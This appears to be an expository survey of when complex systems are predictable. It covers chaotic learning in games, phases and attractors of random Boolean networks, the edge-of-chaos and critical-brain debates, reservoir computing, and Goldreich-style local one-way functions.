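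Chazelle proved in *The Dynamics of Influence Systems* (2012) that almost every perturbation of an influence system, however small, leads it toward a repeating cycle. Agents in these systems repeatedly average their states with their neighbors' states. This pulls nearby states together, so two almost identical histories can diverge only if a threshold in the rules separates them. Complex behavior requires histories that keep passing extremely close to thresholds, which a random perturbation almost always prevents. Worst cases in smoothed analysis are fragile in the same way. The theorem is less useful for forecasting if the cycle is very long or the system takes a very long time to approach it.

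### Players who learn

In all these opinion models, typical behavior is simpler than the worst case. For players who learn to compete with one another, the typical behavior can be chaotic. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 options each and random payoffs that stayed fixed throughout the game. Each player keeps a score Q_i for every option i and updates it by

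Q_i(t + 1) = (1 − α)Q_i(t) + Σ_j Π_ij x_j(t),

where Π_ij is the payoff from playing i against j, and x_j(t) is the probability that the opponent plays j. The player then chooses option i with a probability proportional to e^(βQ_i). The parameter α controls how quickly players forget. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 69 rounds ago counts half as much as a new one. A larger β makes players favor high-scoring options more strongly, and the simulations used β = 0.01.

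The outcome depends mainly on the ratio α/β and on the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. In a zero-sum game Γ = −1, and with unrelated payoffs Γ = 0. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, describe the following pattern:

| Payoffs | Short memory (large α/β) | Long memory (small α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ < 0) | One fixed point | Chaos |
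| Unrelated (Γ near 0) | One fixed point | Often cycles |
| Aligned (Γ > 0) | One fixed point | One of many fixed points |

In the chaotic cases, players keep changing their strategies in response to each other. A player may favor an option for a while and later choose it with a probability as low as 10^−72. Galla and Farmer found the most complicated behavior at a correlation of about −0.6 with almost perfect memory. They also compared their parameters with estimates from laboratory experiments, which suggested that real people may learn near or inside the chaotic region. Most of those experiments used games with few options, so this is weak evidence about complicated games.

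Adding players makes learning less likely to settle. In two-player zero-sum games, Sanders and colleagues observed chaos only in the limit as α/β approaches zero, but with three or more players it occurs over a range of values. They calculated that the region in which learning reaches a unique fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. They relied mostly on theory, which assumes a very large number of options, because simulating a game with ten players and ten options each would require 100 billion random payoffs. Their simulations also showed that learning can look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle, so a short simulation may give the wrong impression.

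A simpler kind of learning shows why players with more options settle less often. Two players with unrelated random payoffs take turns switching to their best reply. Each new reply is equally likely to be any of the player's options. The players reach a pure equilibrium if the reply repeats that player's latest choice, but they enter a cycle if it repeats an earlier one. With more options, the players try more of them before any repeat, which gives them more ways to enter a cycle. From a random start, they reach an equilibrium about 88% of the time with two options each, 48% with ten and 23% with 50. In 2019 Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer showed that such best-reply cycles predict when six well-known learning rules fail to converge in random games.

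A computer can quickly find an equilibrium in almost any game with random payoffs, but the players may never reach it, so it would often be a poor forecast of what they do.

Anyone who knows the payoffs, the learning rule and the exact current scores can calculate the next thousand rounds with little computation, even when the learning is chaotic. Prediction is harder for an opponent who sees only past play. Such an opponent could look for similar past situations and predict that what followed them will happen again. If the play varies in 20 independent directions, finding a past situation that matches to within a tenth of the range in each direction takes roughly 10^20 observations. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are therefore impossible to learn with any method. This kind of prediction can work when there are fewer dimensions. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x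 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even when both players have just two options, but that chaos is low-dimensional.

Sanders and colleagues compare α/β and Γ to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether a flow will be turbulent without calculating the path of every eddy. Similarly, a forecaster may be able to predict whether learning will settle without predicting any particular move. Sanders and colleagues calculated their boundary for games with random payoffs, but many real games have more structure. Congestion games, for instance, have a potential function, which games with independently drawn payoffs would almost never have.

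## Ordered, chaotic and critical Boolean networks

Two parameters roughly determine whether learning settles in random games, and a single number plays a similar role for a large family of random networks. Stuart Kauffman introduced these networks in 1969 as a model of how genes switch one another on and off. Each of N nodes is on (1) or off (0) and takes input from K nodes chosen at random. Its rule is a table giving its next value for each of the 2^K combinations of input values. Each entry in the table is 1 with probability p, the bias, and 0 otherwise. The wiring and rules then stay fixed, and all nodes update at once. Unlike in the majority networks described earlier, each node follows its own arbitrary rule, and influence between nodes mostly runs one way. Kauffman interpreted the attractors of such a network as the cell types that one set of genes can produce.

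### The critical condition

Suppose two copies of a network differ in a single node. On average, K other nodes have that node as an input. Each of them looks up one table entry in the first copy and a different entry in the second. The two entries are independent, so one is 1 and the other 0 with probability 2p(1 − p). After one step, the copies therefore differ on average in

2Kp(1 − p)

nodes. The network is ordered if this number is below 1, chaotic if it is above 1, and critical if it equals 1. With unbiased rules (p = 0.5), the critical value of K is 2. Derrida and Pomeau (1986), in *Random Networks of Automata*, explained in this way why simulations had behaved so differently above K = 2. Their "annealed approximation" gives the network new random wiring and rules at every step, so that earlier steps can't create correlations.

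For K = 3, the number is 1.5 if p = 0.5 and 0.54 if p = 0.9. Multiplying repeatedly by these values gives the average size of a disturbance that starts with one flipped node:

| Step | p = 0.5 (chaotic) | p = 0.9 (ordered) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.002 |

Even in the chaotic network, about 42% of disturbances die out by chance. The others grow until the changed nodes start to affect the same neighbors. If the copies differ in a share d of their nodes, all three inputs of a node match with probability (1 − d)^3, so the share at the next step is ½[1 − (1 − d)^3]. Growth stops at d = 38.2%, where this formula leaves d unchanged.

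In a critical network, the average size of a disturbance stays constant, even though most disturbances die out. With K = 2 and p = 0.5, only about 2% of disturbances in a very large network last for 100 steps. By then, the surviving disturbances have spread to about 50 nodes on average.

### What the phases mean for prediction

Suppose a forecaster records 1% of the starting values incorrectly. In the chaotic network with K = 3, more than a third of the forecast values are wrong after about 14 steps. Any starting difference eventually leads to the same 38% of values being wrong, so by then a forecast from a made-up starting state would be about as accurate. Reducing the initial error to 0.1% delays this by only about six steps. In the ordered network, the errors soon disappear. The share of nodes that are on is easy to forecast in both networks because it stays close to p.

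The same calculation gives a rough settling time. If we take the two copies to be one network's states at consecutive steps, the nodes that differ are those still changing. In the ordered network, their number shrinks by a factor of 0.54 per step, so in a network of 1,000 nodes, the expected number still changing after 20 steps is about 0.004. With fixed wiring, however, a few small loops may keep switching forever. In *Fixed points of Boolean networks with sparse connections*, Marcus, Turner and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two phases by how many nodes still fluctuate at long times. This is at most a finite number in the frozen phase, however large the network, and a fixed share of the nodes in the other phase.

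According to *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* (Fink and Sheldon, 2023), the length of attractors does not grow with the size of the network in the frozen phase, but it does in the chaotic phase. The extreme case is K = N, where every state leads to a completely random next state. On average, such a network with 100 nodes passes through about 7 × 10^14 states before it enters a cycle of about the same length, but it has only about 35 attractors.

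### How many attractors does a critical network have?

Kauffman's simulations suggested that the number of attractors in critical networks with K = 2 grows like √N. This interested biologists because the number of cell types in an organism also seemed to grow like the square root of the number of genes. Kauffman had started each network from up to 200 random states and counted the different attractors it reached. This method misses attractors that few starting states lead to.

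Bilke and Sjunnesson, in *Stability of the Kauffman Model*, simplified the problem by deleting nodes that can't affect the long-run behavior. Some rules ignore all their inputs, so their nodes become constant after one step. Substituting these constants into other rules makes more nodes constant, and the substitution can be repeated. They then removed any node that influences no remaining node. With these reductions, they could check every state of networks with up to 32 nodes, and they found that the number of attractors grew linearly with N.

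Linear growth was also an underestimate. Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, calculated the average number of cycles of each length separately. The number of cycles of length 2 grows like N^(1/3), length 4 like N, length 6 like N^(7/3) and length 7 like N^3. The exponents have no upper limit, so the total grows faster than any power of N. They also repeated the simulations with different amounts of sampling. With 100 starting states per network, the count closely followed √N, while earlier researchers had used 1,000 and found linear growth. The supposed √N law had therefore depended on the amount of sampling.

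Fink and Sheldon proved that in critical networks with K = 1, where every node copies or inverts its single input, the average number of attractors grows like (2/√e)^N, or about 1.213^N. These networks consist of loops with trees branching off them, and only the loops affect the attractors. Rare networks with unusually many nodes in loops account for most of this average. For N = 10,000, the average is roughly 10^839, but half of all such networks have fewer than about 118 nodes in loops, and therefore at most 2^118, or about 3 × 10^35, attractors.

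In *Permutation theory governs attractors of critical Boolean networks with connectivity one*, Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for attractor lengths. The length of the longest cycle is the least common multiple of the loop lengths, or twice that. The average attractor length in a network is within a constant factor of the longest. This gives three growth rates, shown here with the values of their leading terms for N = 10,000. These values are rough because the corrections can be large at this size.

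| Network | Longest attractor | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | exp[(ln N)²/8] | 40,000 |
| Mean over all networks | exp[N^(1/3)] | 2 billion |
| Most extreme | exp[√(N ln N)] | 10^132 |

A random sample of networks will probably contain none of the networks that dominate the mean, so simulations can greatly underestimate it. The typical value is usually more relevant to a forecaster who has one network to predict.

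### Chaos and computational hardness

These long cycles are as easy to predict as those of the copying rings described earlier. In a K = 1 network, a node's value at step T is the starting value of the node T places back along its chain of inputs, possibly inverted.

Chaotic networks can have shortcuts too, as Rule 90 does. Suppose each node has three inputs and becomes 1 exactly when an odd number of them are 1. Flipping a node changes every node that reads it, so a disturbance initially triples at each step. But the rule is linear modulo 2, so for 1,000 nodes, a computer can find the state after a trillion steps by squaring a 1,000-by-1,000 table of 0s and 1s about 40 times and combining the results. It can also find any fixed points by elimination, as in XOR-SAT.

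Conversely, a network in the ordered phase can still be hard to analyze. Finding a fixed point is NP-hard in the worst case when nodes may follow arbitrary rules. Suppose we take a hard network of 100 nodes and add 9,900 nodes that are always 0. The average effect of a flip falls by a factor of 100, so the network looks extremely ordered, but finding a fixed point is as hard as before. If we instead add a separate network of the linear kind, which has a fixed point with every node at 0, the combined network looks chaotic, and finding a fixed point is no easier.

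The phase affects how much computation it typically takes to find a fixed point, although the expected number of fixed points is exactly 1 in every phase. In any given state, each node's rule reproduces the node's value with probability p if the node is on and 1 − p if it is off. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the state is a fixed point, and summing the products over all 2^N states gives the expected number of fixed points, (p + 1 − p)^N = 1.

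With K = 3 and p = 0.9, Bilke and Sjunnesson's procedure freezes nearly all nodes in a large network, and a computer can search the few that remain. With p = 0.5, their equation for the frozen part implies that only about 1% of nodes freeze. Removing the nodes that influence nothing still leaves more than 90% of the network. For a 1,000-node network, checking every state of the remaining nodes would take more than 2^900 steps. This is a reason to expect difficulty but doesn't prove it, because a better algorithm might do much less work.

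### Are real gene networks critical?

Biologists have built many Boolean models of particular cell processes, such as the cell cycle or the response to a hormone, with rules based on experiments. *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks* (Daniels, Kim and colleagues, 2018) examined 66 of these models, with between 5 and 321 nodes. It measured their average sensitivity, the expected number of nodes that differ one step after a single node is flipped. The values clustered around 1, which suggested that the networks were nearly critical.

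Random networks with the same number of links and the same average bias were much more chaotic. One reason is that genes with many regulators tend to have strongly biased rules. Suppose half the nodes have two inputs and p = 0.5, and the other half have six inputs and p = 0.1. The expected sensitivities of their rules are 1 and 1.08, so the average is 1.04. But putting the average number of inputs (4) and the average of p(1 − p) (0.17) into the formula gives 1.36.

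Another reason is that most rules are canalizing, which means that one input can fix the output regardless of the others. For example, suppose proteins X and Y can each switch on a gene unless a repressor Z is present, so the rule is "(X or Y) and not Z". If Z is present, the gene is off regardless of X and Y. If Z is absent and X is present, the gene is on regardless of Y. A rule like this is called nested canalizing, because its inputs can be ordered so that each one can fix the output when the earlier ones haven't.

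Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, collected 122 models with 5,112 rules, of which 94.4% were nested canalizing. The average sensitivity across models was 1.0014, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Nested canalizing rules explain much of why the average is so close to 1. With three inputs, such rules either resemble "X and Y and Z", with a sensitivity of 0.75, or resemble the repressor example, with a sensitivity of 1.25. If both kinds are equally likely, the mean is 1, and a similar result holds for any number of inputs. The classical formula correlated weakly with the measured sensitivities (r = 0.31), but a version that discounts redundant inputs correlated strongly (r = 0.95).

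Half of the models in this survey came from the Cell Collective, the database that Daniels and colleagues had used, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier survey. Kadelka and colleagues also warn that the experts who wrote the rules may have introduced biases. If modelers prefer simple "and", "or" and "not" rules, canalization will look more common than it is in cells.

*Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos* (Park, Costa and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 72 models from the same database and reached the opposite conclusion. It reproduced the sensitivities near 1, so the disagreement is mainly about what these values mean.

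Park and colleagues first object to the treatment of source nodes, which represent external conditions and keep their value. Flipping a source node changes the environment permanently, while flipping an internal node is a temporary disturbance. Suppose a model has 20 nodes, five of which are source nodes. If flipping a source node changes three nodes at the next step, including itself, and flipping an internal node changes 0.5 nodes on average, the average sensitivity is (5 × 3 + 15 × 0.5)/20 = 1.125, even though the internal dynamics are well inside the ordered phase. The real models had almost five source nodes on average. When Park and colleagues flipped only internal nodes, most sensitivities fell below 1. In a model of gut microbes, the sensitivity dropped from about 1 to 0.39.

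Park and colleagues also tracked the effects of a flip beyond the first step. In a 14-node model of the cell cycle in the plant *Arabidopsis*, a flip changes more than 1.2 nodes on average after one step and about 1.7 in the long run. But the model has only one attractor, a cycle of 11 states, so both copies end up going through the same cycle, one ahead of the other. To ignore such delays, the researchers averaged each node's value over time in each copy and added up the differences between the copies. They called this sum fragility. It is zero for the *Arabidopsis* model, and only two of the 72 models had a fragility above 1 when the source nodes were fixed.

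The choice of measure depends on the forecast. A delay matters when predicting every gene's state at a particular moment, but it usually doesn't when predicting which type of cell will develop, and for that Park and colleagues' measure is more useful. But an average can hide rare, important failures. In their model of tumor cell migration, most disturbances vanished at once, while the rest often led to very different outcomes.

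In *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, Kadelka (2026) accepts that properly accounting for source nodes moves most models toward the ordered phase. But the models cover separate processes, and Park and colleagues leave open whether a whole cell, in which many such processes interact, is critical. Some evidence comes from living cells. *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (2019) argues that gene networks are critical or slightly ordered, and finds that data on 1,200 yeast mutants suggest they are slightly ordered.

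Most of these measures start from random states, but a mature cell spends most of its time in an attractor. Bavisetty, Wheeler and Kadelka (2025), in *Attractors are less stable than their basins*, compared the two situations using the collection of 122 models. They calculated exact results for 42 models with at most 20 nodes and estimated results for 95 with at most 64 nodes. A single flip was more likely to send a network to a different attractor if the network was in an attractor than if it was still approaching one.

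A Boolean network's fixed states can be more sensitive to perturbation than its average state. One three-node network has two fixed states, 100 and 110. Five of its eight states lead to one of them and three to the other. Flipping the middle node switches directly between the two fixed states. In either one, only one of the three possible flips leaves the final outcome unchanged, compared with 58% of flips averaged over all eight states. Canalizing rules tend to produce the same output most of the time, which leaves attractors close together. A forecaster who tests a model only from random starting states may therefore overestimate how reliably a mature cell keeps its type.

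## Do adaptive systems evolve toward the edge of chaos?

Many models of gene networks have sensitivities close to the critical value. Stuart Kauffman, Norman Packard and Chris Langton suggested a possible reason, which is that natural selection favors systems at the boundary between order and chaos. This "edge of chaos" hypothesis combines three claims:

1. Systems compute best near the boundary.
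2. Selection or learning moves systems toward it.
3. Systems at the boundary are the hardest to predict.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a feedback mechanism might hold a system at the boundary even if the system computed nothing useful there.

### Langton's λ parameter

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, looked for the boundary among cellular automata. If a cell has K possible states and its neighborhood contains N cells, a rule table lists the cell's next state for each of K^N combinations. Langton chose one state as "quiescent" and defined

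λ = (K^N − n)/K^N,

where n is the number of table entries that lead to the quiescent state. With two states, 0 and 1, and 0 as the quiescent one, λ is the share of 1s in the table, much like the bias p in Kauffman's networks.

In one series of simulations, Langton used a ring of 128 cells with four states and five-cell neighborhoods, and raised λ by changing a few table entries at a time. The transient was longest in the middle of the range:

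| λ | Typical transient (steps) | Later behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | Periodic |
| 0.45 | 1,000 | Periodic |
| 0.50 | 12,000 | Periodic |
| 0.65 | 10 | Chaotic |
| 0.75 | 1 | Chaotic |

Near the transition, some patterns stayed in place while others traveled along the ring and collided with them. Langton argued that a computer needs these behaviors to store information, transmit it, and let stored and transmitted information interact. Information doesn't travel in ordered automata, and it is soon lost in noise in chaotic ones.

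These simulations measured conditions that computation seems to require, but not how well any automaton performed a task. λ is also only a rough guide to behavior, since different rule tables became chaotic at different values and many jumped straight from order to chaos. Langton warned that λ works poorly for automata with few states and small neighborhoods.

### Packard's experiment and its repetition

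In 1988 Packard tested whether evolution would find the edge of chaos. In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield describe the experiment and their attempt to repeat it. Packard's automata had two states and seven-cell neighborhoods, so each rule table had 128 entries. Their task was to turn every cell to 1 if the starting row contained more 1s than 0s, and every cell to 0 otherwise. This is difficult because the answer depends on the whole row, while each cell responds to only seven cells.

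Packard used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of rules, removes the worst, and replaces them with mutated combinations of the others. The rules began evenly spread over all values of λ. After 100 generations they clustered around 0.24 and 0.83, close to the values of about 0.25 and 0.80 where he had found that automata typically change between order and chaos. Packard concluded that evolution tends to select rules near the transition when they have to compute something complex.

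Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar algorithm 30 times, with 100 rules per run and rings of 149 cells. Their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near Packard's critical values.

They argued that the task itself calls for a λ near 1/2. Swapping every 0 and 1 in the starting row also swaps the correct answer, so a good rule should treat the two symbols alike. A rule with a much lower λ maps more neighborhoods to 0 than to 1. On some rows with a narrow majority of 1s, it will reduce the 1s to less than half and then give the wrong answer. The best rule they tested, which Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had designed for another purpose, has a λ of exactly 1/2. It scored about 0.98, while the best evolved rules scored about 0.95.

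Chance also pushes λ toward 1/2. If we fill a 128-entry rule table by tossing coins, λ has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a value of 0.25 is more than five standard deviations from the mean. When Mitchell and colleagues turned off selection, leaving only mutation and recombination, most of the population moved toward 1/2 within ten generations. With selection on, the population later formed two peaks, one on each side of 1/2. Rules in the lower peak turned nearly everything to 0 unless there was a large block of 1s, which they expanded. Rules in the upper peak did the reverse. Both strategies were easier to find than a balanced rule but made more mistakes.

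The known difference in design did not explain the conflicting results. Packard had penalized new rules that were too similar to existing ones, to keep the population diverse. Mitchell and colleagues added a similar penalty in 20 further runs and got almost the same distribution as before. They suspected that Packard's algorithm included other mechanisms that he did not report. He also did not report the scores of rules at each λ, so we can't tell whether the rules in his clusters were good at the task.

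This removed the main experimental support for the claim that selection for computation leads to the edge of chaos, but it did not show that critical dynamics are useless. A random rule with λ = 1/2 is usually chaotic, but the Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule, which has the same λ, sends orderly signals along the row and then settles. A defender of the hypothesis might call that behavior critical, but would then need a way to measure criticality that doesn't depend on how well the rule computes.

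### Networks that tune themselves

There is better evidence that systems can reach a critical point without anyone adjusting them. Bornholdt and Rohlf (2000), in *Topological Evolution of Dynamical Networks*, simulated networks in which each node is +1 or −1 and takes the sign of the sum of its inputs, some of which count negatively. They repeated the following steps:

1. Run the network until it reaches an attractor.
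2. Pick a node at random.
3. If the node never changes during the attractor, give it a new input from a random node. If it does change, remove one of its inputs.

Networks of 1,024 nodes evolved to an average of about 2.55 inputs per node, whether they started with 1.5 or 3. The critical value for very large networks of this kind is 2. In networks of N nodes, the evolved average exceeded 2 by about 12.4/N^0.47, which would be 0.02 for a million nodes.

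Under this rule, when nodes have few inputs, most of them are frozen and gain links, and when they have many, most keep changing and lose links. The frozen share drops steeply near the critical point, so gains and losses balance close to it. Several variants of the rule had the same effect, and *Modeling complex systems with adaptive networks* (2013) argues that we should expect such tuning under fairly general conditions. But if active nodes gained links and frozen nodes lost them, the network would move away from the critical point.

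This model does not reward computation, so it supports self-tuning but not the idea that systems become critical because they compute better in that state. Bornholdt and Rohlf speculated that evolution might treat genes similarly, by giving new inputs to genes whose activity never changes. An early estimate for the bacterium *E. coli* was two to three inputs per gene, and their formula gives 2.25 for a network of 4,000 nodes. This is weak evidence, because the critical number of inputs depends on the rules the genes follow.

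In 1987, Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described another kind of self-tuning, which they called self-organized criticality. In their sandpile model, we drop grains one at a time onto random squares of a grid. A square with four grains topples and sends one to each neighbor, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge of the grid disappear. Grains accumulate when the pile is low, and avalanches remove them faster than we add them when it is too high, so the pile settles into a state in between, with avalanches of all sizes. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) explains that this mechanism requires slow driving and fast relaxation, which in the sandpile means that each avalanche ends before the next grain falls.

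### The critical brain debate

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported avalanches of electrical activity in cultured rat cortex. The frequency of avalanches involving s electrodes fell roughly as s^(−3/2), up to the size of the array. Activity in one region led, on average, to activity in one other region. Both results fit a critical branching process, in which each event triggers one more on average. Flipping a node in a critical Boolean network likewise flips one other node on average.

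*Critical role for resource constraints in neural models* lists the benefits that researchers attribute to this state, including flexibility, efficient information transfer and greater storage capacity. Drug experiments provide some further support. In 2005 Clayton Haldeman and Beggs found that chemicals making neurons fire more or less readily shifted avalanche sizes away from a power law. Tian, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain*, judge that considerable evidence supports the hypothesis, but report that researchers still dispute how widespread criticality is and what it does.

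Many of these disputes concern measurement:

- **Fitting.** *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) warns that data can resemble a power law over a narrow range but not over a wider one, and that many simple fitting methods are unreliable.
- **Sampling.** Electrodes record only a fraction of the neurons, which can bias the measured sizes.
- **Time bins.** Researchers divide a recording into short intervals and count consecutive active ones as a single avalanche. Wider intervals merge separate avalanches and can change the exponent.
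- **Exponents.** If sizes follow s^(−a), durations follow T^(−b), and average size grows with duration as T^c, a common test of criticality is whether c = (b − 1)/(a − 1). A critical branching process passes, with a = 3/2, b = 2 and c = 2. But Sipling and colleagues point out that noncritical systems can pass too, because the relation follows from the absence of a characteristic scale.

Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, applied the tests for criticality from one influential kind of analysis to two systems known not to be critical, and both systems passed every test. The original analysis had found the same signatures of criticality in neuron cultures, brain slices, and anesthetized and awake animals. If these signatures appear equally in anesthetized and awake brains, they are unlikely to explain much about how the brain processes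 information.

Sipling and colleagues favor their own explanation, in which neurons use up energy and other resources that recover slowly. The resource level reflects past activity, and this memory can produce long-range correlations without a critical point. In one model, power laws appeared across a more than threefold range of recovery times. To test their explanation, they propose slowing energy production in cultured neurons. The power law should soon disappear if the culture is critical, but survive over a wide range if their explanation is right. They also question whether brains need optimal processing, since good-enough performance might use less energy.

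### Reservoir computers and language models

Engineers can use reservoir computers to test directly whether a system computes better near the edge of chaos. A reservoir computer is a fixed network, often with random links, that receives an input signal. Training changes only how the computer combines the nodes' signals into an output. Many simulations found the best performance near the transition to instability, but they mostly used one family of node types.

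*Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?* (Carroll, 2020) reports simulations of 100-node reservoirs with other types of nodes. Some received one variable of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, and were used to reproduce another. With one set of parameters, the error was smallest just before the network became unstable. With another set, the error grew as the network approached instability, because its state no longer tracked the input reliably. In a different reservoir, the nodes still tracked the input near the edge, but their signals matched the desired output poorly.

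Carroll searched for parameters that produced each outcome, so these examples disprove a general rule but don't show how often it fails. *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* (2019) had also found both good and poor performance at the edge, and the tutorial *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) acknowledges that the rule is not universal.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, tested a different idea, that training data near the edge of chaos is the most useful for language models. They trained separate copies of the small language model GPT-2 to predict different elementary cellular automata. They then retrained only each model's input and output layers and tested it on visual reasoning puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on complex rules generally did better, but those trained on some chaotic rules, including 105,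 146 and 150, did poorly on the harder tasks.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best training data is complex but not too chaotic, and suggested that these chaotic rules may be too random to predict. That explanation is doubtful for Rules 105 and 150. Under both, a cell's next value depends only on whether the number of 1s among three cells is odd or even, so they can be predicted with the same kind of shortcut as Rule 90. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues as evidence that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable, but the experiment did not support this.

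Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained models first on automata and then on ordinary text or code. Each automaton's rule was a small neural network with random weights. This first stage reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to 6%. They measured the complexity of the automaton data by its compressed size as a percentage of its original size. Automata that compressed to 30–40% worked best for code, which itself compresses to about 32%. For web text, which compresses to 60–70%, the best automata were in the least compressible group, at over 50%. The best level of complexity therefore depended on the task, and the experiment found no level that was too high for web text.

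### Is prediction hardest at the edge?

Langton considered both ends of the λ range predictable because automata there soon either freeze into short cycles or become chaotic. Near the transition, finding out which will happen may take a very long time. Langton called this the "freezing problem" and conjectured that it is undecidable, like the halting problem. On a finite ring, simulation eventually gives the answer, but at λ = 0.50 the transient grew roughly exponentially with the number of cells. A computer can quickly run the 12,000 steps needed for 128 cells, but with 512 cells, no transient had ended after ten million steps.

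However, "it will become chaotic" is a forecast about the type of behavior, not about any particular cell. In random Boolean networks, which phase is hardest to predict depends on the observable:

| What to predict | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will most nodes soon stop changing? | Yes | Hard to say | No |
| Exact state, from slightly wrong data | Errors die out | Average error stays constant | Errors spread widely |
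| Effect of flipping one node | Small | Almost any size | Dies out or reaches a fixed share of nodes |

The chaotic phase is therefore worse than the critical phase for predicting exact states, but a single flip has the widest range of outcomes in the critical phase. In a large critical network with K = 2 and p = 0.5, about 37% of flips affect no other node, about 8% cause a total of at least 100 changes, and about 0.8% cause at least 10,000. A forecaster who doesn't know the wiring can't tell how many changes the next flip will cause, but the probability of at least s changes is close to 0.8/√s for large s. Most other critical branching processes follow the same formula with a different constant.

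The sandpile also combines unpredictable events with simple averages. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a new grain causes no toppling about 55% of the time, yet the average is about 366 topplings per grain. We can calculate this average without simulating any avalanches, because each grain moves like a random walker until it falls off the edge. Single avalanches are hard to forecast mainly because the forecaster usually doesn't know the height of every square, which would be enough to simulate the next avalanche exactly.

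Near a critical point, even averages can be hard to forecast if the forecaster has to estimate the system's distance from that point. If each event triggers m others on average, with m below 1, the average total, including the first event, is 1/(1 − m). Raising m from 0.50 to 0.51 increases this total from 2 to about 2.04, but raising m from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total from 50 to 100.

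## Random local dynamics that are hard to predict almost everywhere

A forecaster who doesn't know the wiring of a critical network can't tell how far the next disturbance will spread. Cryptographers study networks in which some questions seem to stay hard even for someone who knows every link and rule. The wiring and starting state are random, and every part follows the same small rule. These networks are the best evidence that a problem can be hard without an adversary designing it, although the hard question is often not the one a forecaster asks.

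### Goldreich's function

In *Candidate One-Way Functions Based on Expander Graphs*, Goldreich (2000) proposed a function that turns n input bits into n output bits. A fixed table, the same for every output, gives each output bit from the values of a small set of ℓ input bits. Applying the function is one step of a Kauffman network in which all nodes share a rule. Goldreich suggested ℓ from 7 to 16 and n from a few hundred to a few thousand.

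Computing the output takes n table lookups, which can run in parallel. Goldreich conjectured that finding an input that produces a given output takes exponential time for most tables if the wiring is well spread. The function would then be one-way, like those that exist in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt.

A natural way to recover the input is to work through the output bits one at a time, keeping a list of all partial inputs consistent with the bits processed so far. Suppose the first i output bits depend on u different input bits between them. Those input bits have 2^u possible settings and the output bits have at most 2^i, so the list has at least 2^(u−i) entries on average. For n = 256 and ℓ = 16, Goldreich calculated that with a random wiring, u − i almost certainly reaches 105 at some point, whatever order the output bits are processed in. The list then has about 4 × 10^31 entries.

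This calculation also shows that some wirings make a step easy to undo. If each output reads ℓ consecutive inputs, as in a one-dimensional cellular automaton, u − i never exceeds ℓ − 1. For example, a program can undo one step of Rule 30 by working along the row and remembering only the last few cells. A step is also easy to undo whenever each output reads only two inputs, as in a Kauffman network with K = 2.

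### Which rules and wirings survive

Some tables make it easy to recover an input from the output under any wiring. If the table computes a parity, Gaussian elimination recovers an input, as in XOR-SAT. Andrej Bogdanov and Youming Qiao showed in 2009 that recovery is also easy when the table has unequal numbers of 0s and 1s and the output is a constant factor longer than the input.

Longer outputs help an attacker, because each extra bit is another condition on the same inputs. They also let the function serve as a pseudorandom generator, whose m output bits should look like coin tosses. Tan and Vasudevan (2025), in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*, give an example where distinguishing the output from coin tosses is much easier than recovering the input. If each output is the majority of three random inputs, two outputs that share an input tend to agree.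 With a million inputs, 1,000 outputs probably include such a pair, but they are too few to determine the million input bits.

Tan and Vasudevan proved a partial converse for every rule with a fixed number of inputs. Any efficient method that distinguishes m outputs from random bits with advantage ε yields an efficient method that recovers an input from roughly m(n/ε)² outputs, with probability proportional to ε. They also describe a limit that applies to every rule. When each output depends on d inputs, an efficient algorithm can find the input from about n^(⌊2d/3⌋/2) · log n outputs, which is about n^1.5 · log n for d = 5.

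The table below gives the status of the main candidates as of December 2026. XOR-AND with five inputs means x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ (x₄ AND x₅), and XOR-MAJ adds the parity of some inputs to the majority of others, modulo 2.

| Rule | Wiring | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Any | Broken |
| Five-input XOR-AND | Random | Resists broad classes of attack up to n^1.499 outputs, broken at about n^1.5 · log n |
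| XOR-MAJ, fixed size | Random | No published polynomial-time attack at moderate output lengths |
| XOR-MAJ, fixed size | Certain special expanders | Distinguishable from random in polynomial time |
| XOR-MAJ, majority over a fixed share of all inputs | Random | Polynomial-time attack with a small but non-negligible advantage |

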